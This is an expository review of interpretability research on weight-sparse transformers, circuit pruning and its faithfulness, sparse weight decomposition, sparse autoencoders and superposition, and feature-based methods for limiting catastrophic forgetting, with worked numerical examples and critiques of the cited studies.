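*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small transformers trained on Python code with nearly all their weights held at zero. After each optimiser step, the training procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If half the weights are kept, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 becomes 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. The optimiser still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if an update makes its weight large enough to be among those kept.

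The researchers start training with every weight in use, then steadily lower the number allowed to be nonzero over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The researchers set the number of nonzero weights separately from the size of the matrices, so they can widen a layer without adding connections. They also leave each unit at least four nonzero weights, which reduces the number of dead units.

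Besides having sparse weights, these models use a top-k rule that keeps only a quarter of the activations at most points in the network. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between language-modelling performance and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quote that opened it, single or double. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

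For each task, they search for the smallest part of the model that can do it. They divide the model into nodes. A node is a feed-forward unit, one entry of an attention head's query, key or value vector, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of a token's vector. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search works as follows:

1. Each node gets a switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text, for every prompt and every token.
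2. With the model's weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node that is on. An on/off switch has no useful slope, so the method computes the gradient as if the switch changed smoothly.
3. The method then adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer. It also rescales the pruned model's final scores.

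The remaining nodes are sufficient for the task by this measure, because the model can do it with everything else held fixed. To test whether they are also necessary, Gao and colleagues held only the circuit's nodes fixed and left the rest of the model intact. The model then did much worse on the task.

Circuit size here is the number of edges in a circuit, averaged across tasks using the geometric mean. In a comparison of a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss.

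Some of this difference comes from counting edges rather than nodes. The method removes nodes, then counts every nonzero weight between the remaining ones as an edge. Four units that read from the same four entries have 16 edges in a dense model but might have only four in a sparse one. The sparse circuit has fewer connections to explain, but it doesn't necessarily use a sixteenth as many units.

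### The circuit for closing a string

The circuit for matching quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. Two units in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening quote. The first produces a positive value for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The second produces a positive value for a double quote and a negative value for a single one, so it identifies the type.
2. A later attention head uses the first value as its key. The final token's query is practically constant and positive, so the head attends to the opening quote.
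3. The head copies the second value to the final token. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

For example, suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at three other tokens. The opening quote then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98%, of the attention. If the type value is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 at the other tokens, the head outputs 0.98 for a double quote and −0.98 for a single quote.

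This circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect its two units and two attention channels to the rest of the network. The other edges may serve other purposes, so Gao and colleagues also checked one of the circuit's nodes on all kinds of training text. Its activation was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this node as an especially clear example, and other nodes respond to several things.

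### Predicting errors from a circuit

There is stronger evidence that Gao and colleagues understood a second circuit, because they used it to predict mistakes. The task is to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested. One attention head detects open brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. Another head compares this average with a threshold.

An average is a poor way to count open brackets because it depends on the length of the text. One open bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1, while two among 40 tokens give 0.05, so a long nested list can look less nested than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause the model to fail, and the complete model did fail on them. Unmatched brackets in a code comment caused the opposite error. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

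This circuit is less isolated than the one for quotes. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

### Capability, size and cost

Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its pretraining loss. When the number of nonzero weights was held constant, wider models had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. A wider model has more possible positions for each connection, and its units have fewer connections on average. Longer training also lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

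The main obstacle is the computation that widening requires. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors multiply matrices in solid blocks, so they cannot skip much work when the zeros are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuitry for block multiplication is about 16 times as fast as everything else combined. Many units also stop activating during training. The researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think this kind of model is unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

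They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate the dense model's activations into sparse ones and back before every attention and feed-forward layer. The sparse model and bridges are trained to translate accurately and to match the dense model's predictions in mixed runs, where one model starts the computation and the other finishes it.

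To test the link, Gao and colleagues gave both models a double-quoted string. They changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model to its value for a single quote, then translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that affects the answer, but not that the dense model reaches its answer through the same steps. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary.

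### What individual weights do

A weight in one circuit may also have a role in others. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked whether a short rule could identify all the inputs for which a given weight matters. They set the weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then examined the most affected passages and proposed up to 100 rules, such as "the current token is a number", each written as a short computer program.

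They score a rule by restoring the weight in some places only:

- Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight works only where the rule applies. It must be at least 75%.
- Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight works only where the rule does not apply. It must be at most 25%.

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only for numbers lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 90%. If restoring it for everything except numbers lowers the loss only to 2.009, the inverse is 10%, and the rule passes.

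A rule that applied everywhere would also pass both checks, with scores of 100% and 0%, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim exclude rules that cover more than half of all tokens. This limit is lenient, because a rule covering 40% of tokens could pass while explaining little about the weight.

They tested the sparse model from Gao's team, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained for *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. The table gives the share of nonzero feed-forward weights that passed. To pass the strict test, a weight needed a reliably high average score over ten new text samples.

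| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match the strict results. The absolute figures also depend on which language model writes the rules and can shift by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Part of the gap between sparse and dense models may arise because few weights in the dense models have much effect by themselves, which makes any rule for them harder to confirm.

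Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but they count the zeros as explained. In a model with 99% zeros, 99% of the parameters would count as explained even if no rule worked for any of the others. Most of the nonzero weights failed the strict test.

Some of these failures may occur because the rules are simple and mostly use one token or its neighbours. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best rule scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could use tokens up to eight positions back. Even a successful rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rules still add detail to descriptions of whole units. One unit in Gao's model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate rules, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

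### Starting from a trained dense model

Sparse weight decomposition avoids training a sparse model from scratch. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (August 2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues replace a weight matrix W of a trained model with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This places a new set of units between the layer's inputs and outputs. Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. A unit that reads from ten inputs and writes to ten outputs uses 20 connections in place of 100 weights in W.

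The method looks for the A and B that minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of the layer's actual inputs h, with a limit on the total number of nonzero entries. It alternates between adjusting A with B fixed and adjusting B with A fixed. The researchers then rank the new units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the top ones, and fix the others at their averages.

They first replaced a single matrix in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The replacement came close to the original model's loss after training on a few thousand tokens, while transcoders, separate networks that use few active units to imitate a feed-forward layer, needed about a million. At equal accuracy, the replacement's circuits also used fewer connections than transcoder circuits on four standard tasks. Yan and colleagues found similar advantages when they replaced one matrix in models with up to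 27 billion parameters.

To test whether sparse connections caused this advantage, they also split the matrix into two dense factors that reproduce it exactly. Circuits built from these factors needed more connections. The comparison partly depends on how connections are defined, since each dense unit automatically counts as connected to every input and output.

The new units still have far too many connections to be understood at a glance. The GPT-2 matrix has 3,072 × 768 weights, and in the main setting A and B together have half that many nonzero entries, or about 1.2 million. In another analysis, the team lists 9,208 units across 12 layers, or about 767 per layer. If a similar number of units share the 1.2 million entries, each has about 1,500 connections on average. By comparison, the four main components of Gao's circuit for closing strings have 41 connections in total.

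Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small. The errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90, but further training of the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model that they trained from scratch, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 after training on 140 times as much text. That model was only about 68% sparse and had no limit on its activations, so it is a weak substitute for Gao's model. The further training optimized the replacement to predict text rather than imitate GPT-2, so the final circuits may describe the replacement better than the original. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that different settings can yield different units, and they describe their circuits as explanations specific to a task and a procedure.

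### Whether the pruned circuit is the model's own

Gao's circuits are small, but they were selected for study under favourable conditions. The researchers wrote simple, unambiguous tasks, used a training set that included deliberately repetitive code, and examined three circuits that looked simple. Each circuit took a researcher about a day, including removing leftover nodes by hand. The researchers expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and say that some behaviour may have no simple description.

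Pruning may also produce a mechanism that the complete model doesn't use. Drori repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, this time counted in nodes, although on one of three tasks the advantage was less consistent. Drori then compared the circuits with the complete models and found several problems:

- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a girl with "when" and one about a boy with "is". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "she" and "he".
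- In one circuit for choosing a pronoun, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence. In the complete model, the same head attended mainly to the name.
- Some nodes changed their role. One was active for male names in the complete model and for female names, with the opposite sign, after pruning.

In another test, Drori pruned the model using sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two names have opposite genders. A circuit can predict the pronoun in these sentences by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender, so it must have relied mostly on the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender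 sentences.

One cause may be normalisation, a step that rescales a token's vector to a standard size. Suppose the vector has length 10 and the circuit contributes 1 towards the right answer. Normalising the vector to length 1 scales that contribution to 0.1, but if pruning first shrinks the vector to length 2, the contribution becomes 0.5. When Drori kept the original scaling, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model and worse in another, so normalisation doesn't explain everything.

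Drori set inactive nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori switched to zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages might have been more faithful, while adding about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. The criticism therefore applies less directly to Gao's published circuits. It concerns the pruning method, and Drori does not claim that training with sparse weights is a mistake.

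In the original paper, Gao and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They concede that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard, under which replacing an irrelevant node's activation with any value it normally takes should make no difference. They argue that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is reasonable for nodes removed at random, but the pruning method searches for removals that help, and Drori's nonsense task shows that such a search can succeed. Gao and colleagues' test of necessity is a partial safeguard, because it shows that the complete model needs the nodes, though not that it uses them in the same way as the circuit does.

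The bracket experiment is more convincing because the errors occurred in the complete model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also left the rest of the network intact when they removed a weight, so their results don't depend on pruning. A commenter on Drori's post proposes a tougher test for pruned circuits, in which an opponent tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded nodes to switch off.

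### Whether the findings apply to dense models

Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have difficulty with largely the same tokens, overlapping about as much as two dense models trained from different starting points. The long-list error and the bridge experiments also suggest that sparse and dense models share some mechanisms. But a dense model could combine a bracket average with other overlapping methods that the sparse model's circuit would not reveal.

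Removing weights from a trained model may not simplify it either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer makes its weights, but not its computation, more modular. This resembles the earlier result that training for separate clusters did not give those clusters specialised functions.

Dense models may also be easier to interpret than Gao's comparison suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they could describe an ordinary language model's computations as sparsely with its feed-forward units as with sparse autoencoder features, and they use these units to trace circuits. Gao's team pruned dense and sparse models with the same method, so a method better suited to dense models might narrow the 16-fold gap.

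## Sparse features extracted from dense networks

Most networks in use are dense, and training weight-sparse replacements for them takes a lot of compute. A sparse autoencoder leaves the dense network unchanged and expresses the activations of one layer as a sum of a few features, such as a wheel or the colour red. The method assumes that the network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, which may not align with any single unit.

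### Three colours in two units

Superposition lets a layer store more features than it has units, by giving them overlapping directions. In an example from *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), two units represent three colours:

- red is (1, 0)
- green is (−1/2, √3/2), or about (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), or about (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer can read a colour by taking the inner product of the activations with that colour's direction. Pure red gives 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the result is exact. If red and green are both present, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which after ReLU gives the right colours at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel out and every reading is zero.

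The first unit responds to all three colours, so it is polysemantic. But a polysemantic unit doesn't prove superposition. Suppose two units store only two features, at (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, yet both units respond to both features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still read each one to within a set tolerance. According to Lecomte and colleagues (2024), as described in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), polysemantic units can also arise from noise or a sparsity penalty.

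### Why rare features share units

Suppose that each colour is present with probability p, independently of the others. The network could store all three colours as above, or it could give two colours a unit each and always guess the average value for the third. The expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³ if the colours share the units and p(1 − p) if two of them have their own:

| Probability of each colour | Three colours share two units | Two colours have their own units |
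|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 5% | 0.0039 | 0.048 |
| 33% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Sharing causes errors only when two or more colours appear together, and the chance of that falls roughly as the square of p. Leaving out a colour causes an error whenever that colour appears. Sharing is therefore better for rare features and worse for common ones.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found this pattern in small trained networks. Their model passes a list of features x through a narrow layer and is trained to reconstruct it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where each column of W is one feature's direction. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) reports that when features were rare, training compressed several of them into overlapping directions.

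Wider layers have room for many more features, because random directions are nearly perpendicular in a large space. In a layer with 1,000 units, two random vectors of length 1 typically have an inner product of about 0.03 in magnitude. Ten other active features would then disturb the reading of a given feature by about 0.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need directions that overlap less with others, since the network can tolerate less interference with them.

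### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations f, and the decoder uses f to reconstruct x. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses the standard form:

- encoder: f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
- loss = mean squared difference between x̂ and x + λ × mean activation in f

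Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. In Sharma's autoencoder, x has 768 entries and f has 8,192. The penalty keeps most entries of f at zero. A top-k rule can replace the penalty and set the number of active features directly. Another option, JumpReLU, sets a feature to zero if it is below a learned threshold.

For example, suppose that a layer of three units stores four features:

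| Feature | Direction | Inner product with (3, 0, 2) | After top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Wing | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Window | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Propeller | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.8 | 0 |

The encoder computes the inner products and keeps the two largest. The decoder then adds 3 × (1, 0, 0) and 2 × (0, 0, 1), which gives back (3, 0, 2) exactly. The propeller scored fairly high only because its direction overlaps with the wheel's. The rule fails when only a propeller is present, at strength 1, because top-2 also keeps the wing, at 0.8.

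Extracting sparse features produces a sparse description of a network's activations, but the network still computes with all its dense weights. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the related point that decomposing activations does not remove superposition from the network itself. Knowing that wheel and window features are active also doesn't explain how earlier layers detected them or how later layers use them. In a weight-sparse model, by contrast, there are few enough connections for a person to follow.

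### Features in an aircraft classifier

Sharma tested whether extracted features are specific to classes. He trained a convolutional network to sort photographs of aircraft into 70 families, which it did with 92.2% accuracy, and then trained an autoencoder on the network's last group of layers. These layers divide each image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and represent each patch as a vector. For each feature, he collected the 50 test patches that activated it most strongly.

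He chose eight features that were easy to interpret and tested them in two ways. He blurred the 3 × 3 block of patches around each strong activation and counted how often the network's prediction changed. He also set the feature to zero across the whole image and measured how far the score of the correct class fell:

| Main theme of the feature | Largest share from one family | Predictions changed by blurring (random region) | Fall in score when the feature is zero |
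|---|---|---|---|
| Flap fairings | 36% (A330) | 54% (6%) | 0.01 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 78% (DHC-1) | 38% (10%) | 0.08 |
| Airliner windows | 78% (Boeing 737) | 12% (6%) | 0.07 |
| Business-jet windows | 90% (Gulfstream) | 16% (6%) | 0.04 |
| Biplane struts | 98% (DH-82) | 6% (2%) | 0.12 |
| Rear landing gear | 100% (Boeing 737) | 4% (2%) | 0.07 |
| Landing-gear strut and fuselage | 100% (Dash 8) | 24% (2%) | 0.15 |
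| Wing and engine area | 100% (Boeing 747) | 22% (2%) | 0.24 |

Most of these features look class-specific, but the shares cover only the strongest activations, and weaker ones might come from many other families. The test set also averages only about 14 images per family, so 50 patches may come from far fewer than 50 images.

The interventions show that the features identify important parts of the image, but the network doesn't depend on any single feature. Blurring the 3 × 3 block lowered the correct class's score by 4.5 on average, compared with 1.1 for a random block. Setting the feature to zero lowered the score by only 0.1 and never changed a prediction. Blurring probably affects many features at once because it removes everything visible in that area. Sharma suggests that evidence for a class is spread over several features. Removing features in groups would test this.

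The controls are somewhat weak. A random block may show only sky, so part of the difference may come from blurring any part of the aircraft. Sharma also compared each feature with a randomly chosen one, but most features in a sparse code are inactive at any given patch, and setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing.

### What an autoencoder can get wrong

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) lists several objections to sparse autoencoders. One is that the autoencoders don't appear to find canonical features, meaning a single correct set. Training starts from random weights, and different dictionaries can fit the same activations about equally well. To test for this, researchers can train several autoencoders on the same activations and count how many features in one have a close match in the others. Sharma trained only one autoencoder, so his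 results don't show which of the eight features would reappear in another.

Braun and colleagues also doubt that sparsity is always a good guide to interpretability, partly because of work by Chanin and colleagues (2024). One reason is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes on part of the role of a general one. Suppose that one feature represents propellers and another represents the Dash 8, an aircraft that always has them. If their directions are perpendicular and of length 1, a Dash 8 activates both features at strength 1, for a total activation of 2. The autoencoder can lower the total to √2, or 1.41, by adding the propeller direction to the Dash 8 feature and leaving the propeller feature inactive for that aircraft. The reconstruction is just as good, and the code is sparser. But anyone who used the propeller feature to find aircraft with propellers would miss every Dash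 8.

Another objection is that an autoencoder might find readable features in a network that has learned nothing. An untrained language model already assigns each word its own random vector, so an autoencoder could learn one easily described feature for "cat" and another for "dog". Clear features are therefore evidence about training only if they are clearer than those from a randomly initialised copy of the network. Sharma's study does not include this comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the related point that these methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

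Autoencoders also lose information, and how much they lose varies a lot. Sharma's reconstructed 99.8% of the variance in the activations. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weights to Features* that public autoencoders for one Llama model reconstructed only about 57% of the variance on their data. They trained their own, which reached about 90%.

### Can sparse coding recover the true features?

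There is a theoretical reply to the first objection. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that sparse coding can recover a network's true features under certain conditions. Their argument has three steps:

1. Identifiability theory shows that a network trained to classify represents the features behind its data up to a linear transformation. The network may mix the features, but only by adding them in fixed proportions.
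2. If few enough features are active at once, the theory of compressed sensing shows that sparse coding can undo the mixing, even if there are more features than units. It recovers the features but not their order.
3. Nobody knows the true features of real data, so researchers have to measure how interpretable the recovered ones are.

The first step predicts that representations add up. Klindt and colleagues added a vision transformer's representations of an elephant and of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its representation of a single image containing both. In ten further examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline that used only one of the two objects. Adding the images pixel by pixel gave no significant improvement.

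For the third step, they cite older studies of word vectors. In a typical test, people see several words that score high on one dimension and one that doesn't, and have to pick out the one that doesn't belong. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) found that people were right 57% of the time with the original dimensions and 71% with sparse ones. Murphy and colleagues (2012) reported that accuracy rose from 46% to 92% when they replaced a standard dense method with a sparse one.

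The theory assumes that training reaches the best possible solution, that every feature matters for the task, and that the representation preserves all the features. Real networks may violate any of these assumptions. The result also applies to an ideal sparse code, which an autoencoder with a single encoding step may not find. If features always occur together, as the Dash 8 and its propellers do, the data don't force the code to separate them. The theory therefore explains why autoencoders can work, but it can't be used to tell whether a particular autoencoder has succeeded. It also doesn't address the objection about random networks, because it applies only to trained ones.

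Braun and colleagues propose decomposing a network's weights, instead of its activations, into components that would describe the computation itself. They train the components to add up to the original weights, with each as simple as possible and only a few needed for any one input. They recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, including one with superposition, but have yet to make the method work on larger networks.

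### Superposition and forgetting

If features overlap, training on one can disturb another. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, studied this in a small network trained on a sequence of artificial tasks with known features. They measured a feature's overlap by summing the squared projections of the other features onto its direction. In the colour example, each colour scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

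Features overlapped more when fewer of them were active at once, as the theory predicts, but greater overlap did not always increase forgetting. The features that faded most were weakly represented and overlapped heavily. Strongly represented features resisted forgetting even when they overlapped heavily. However, Wasilewski and colleagues measured forgetting by the length of a feature's vector, which doesn't show whether the vector has turned away from the direction the next layer uses. They also trained the network on old examples throughout, so the results may not hold without this rehearsal.

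### Protecting features instead of weights

Ning and colleagues use autoencoder features to limit forgetting in language models. They argue that methods such as EWC, which penalise changes to important weights, are too coarse because each weight serves many features. In a test with one training run per setting, a model trained with a strong EWC penalty kept 99% of what it learned, but its scores just after training on each task averaged only 0.41. With the weaker penalty that they chose, the average was 0.58 and the model kept 90%.

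Their method keeps a pretrained autoencoder frozen and uses it to measure how far each feature drifts from its original value during training. If dᵢ is the average drift of feature i, the loss is

task loss + β × mean of pᵢ max(0, dᵢ − ε)² + α × mean of max(0, δmᵢ − dᵢ)².

Here pᵢ is how strongly to protect feature i, and mᵢ is how much the new task uses it, both between 0 and 1. Only drift beyond the budget ε adds to the sum. With ε = 0.2, a fully protected feature that drifts by 0.5 adds (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. The last term requires a minimum change in the features that the new task uses, so the model can't avoid forgetting just by learning less.

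One version stores no old data and protects every feature that the new task doesn't use. The other stores activations from 200 old examples per task and protects all features on those examples. In both, a feature counts as partly used if its direction is similar to that of a used feature. This may help if the autoencoder has split one concept into several features.

Ning and colleagues tested Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B on TRACE, a sequence of eight varied tasks such as summarising meetings and completing code. They also tested Gemma on ten biomedical tasks. The table gives the average score over all tasks at the end of training:

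| Method | TRACE, Gemma | TRACE, Llama | Biomedical, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 0.556 | 0.482 |
| EWC | 0.524 | 0.564 | 0.477 |
| Feature protection, no old data | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.501 |
| SAE-FD, stored activations | 0.565 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| Feature protection, stored activations | 0.559 | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| O-LoRA, separate weights per task | 0.627 | 0.602 | 0.509 |

Without old data, feature protection beat EWC by only 0.01 to 0.02, which on TRACE with Gemma is within the variation between the three training runs. Its practical advantage is that it stores only 197 kilobytes per task, compared with 6.5 gigabytes for EWC. Storing activations helped more, especially on the biomedical tasks. O-LoRA, which gives each task its own small set of weights, did best on TRACE with Gemma, so reserving parameters can still work better than protecting features.

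Ning and colleagues also tested whether features separate tasks better than units do. For each of two tasks, they took the top 5% of features and the top 5% of units, then trained a classifier to predict which task a direction belonged to. The classifier scored 0.87 to 0.88 for features and 0.50 for units, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports their argument, but they selected features by activation and units by estimated importance, so the different selection rules may explain part of the gap.

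### How much the autoencoder contributes

All these methods constrain activations, and a simpler constraint without an autoencoder might work as well. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with its own method, which stores activations from 200 examples per task and trains the model to keep their features similar. The method preserves both the overall direction of the feature vector and the strength of the features that were active.

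On TRACE with the language model Vicuna-7B, SAE-FD reached an average of 53.5%, compared with a published 43.4% for O-LoRA. When Zhang and colleagues matched raw activations instead of features, the model still reached 51.3%, so about 8 of the 10 points didn't require an autoencoder. With Mistral-7B, matching features instead of raw activations raised the average by only 0.3 points but reduced forgetting from 3.3 to 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the published scores come from experiments with different settings. When Ning's team ran both methods on Gemma, O-LoRA scored higher than SAE-FD on TRACE (0.627 compared with 0.565) and slightly lower on the biomedical tasks.

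*Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Faber, Filus and Pawela, October 2026) reports a more detailed comparison for image classifiers. After each task, the method trains a top-k autoencoder on the representations of stored images. For each image, it finds the directions in which a small change would alter the active features most, and penalises later changes in those directions. For example, if the active features depend only on the first two entries of a representation, a change in the third is not penalised. The method also keeps training the model on the stored images (rehearsal).

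With a pretrained vision transformer, the method beat three standard rehearsal methods in class-incremental tests on three datasets. To find out whether the autoencoder mattered, Faber and colleagues replaced its directions with an equal number of random ones, with the principal components of the representations (the directions in which they vary most), and with directions taken from the classifier's weights:

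| Protected directions | CUB-200 (birds) | ImageNet-R | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best standard rehearsal method) | 68.9% | 58.4% | 63.9% |
| Random | 70.7% | 61.1% | 71.7% |
| Principal components | 71.6% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| Classifier weights | 67.3% | 56.7% | 77.3% |
| Autoencoder | 72.6% | 61.4% | 76.1% |

Random directions alone account for about 8 of the 12 points gained on CIFAR-100 and for nearly all of the gain on ImageNet-R. The autoencoder's lead over principal components is about 1 point on two datasets and almost zero on the third, and each method was trained only three times. Part of the gain over standard rehearsal probably comes from extra memory, because the method keeps a separate set of up to 500 images from the end of each task, while the standard methods keep 500 in total.

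When Faber and colleagues trained a network from scratch, the method lost its advantage over standard rehearsal, reaching 28.5% on CIFAR-100 compared with 36.3% for the best standard method. An autoencoder trained early in the training sequence is fitted to representations that may still need to change a lot, so protecting them could hold back later learning. But the pretrained and from-scratch experiments also used different network designs, so they don't show that pretraining made the difference.
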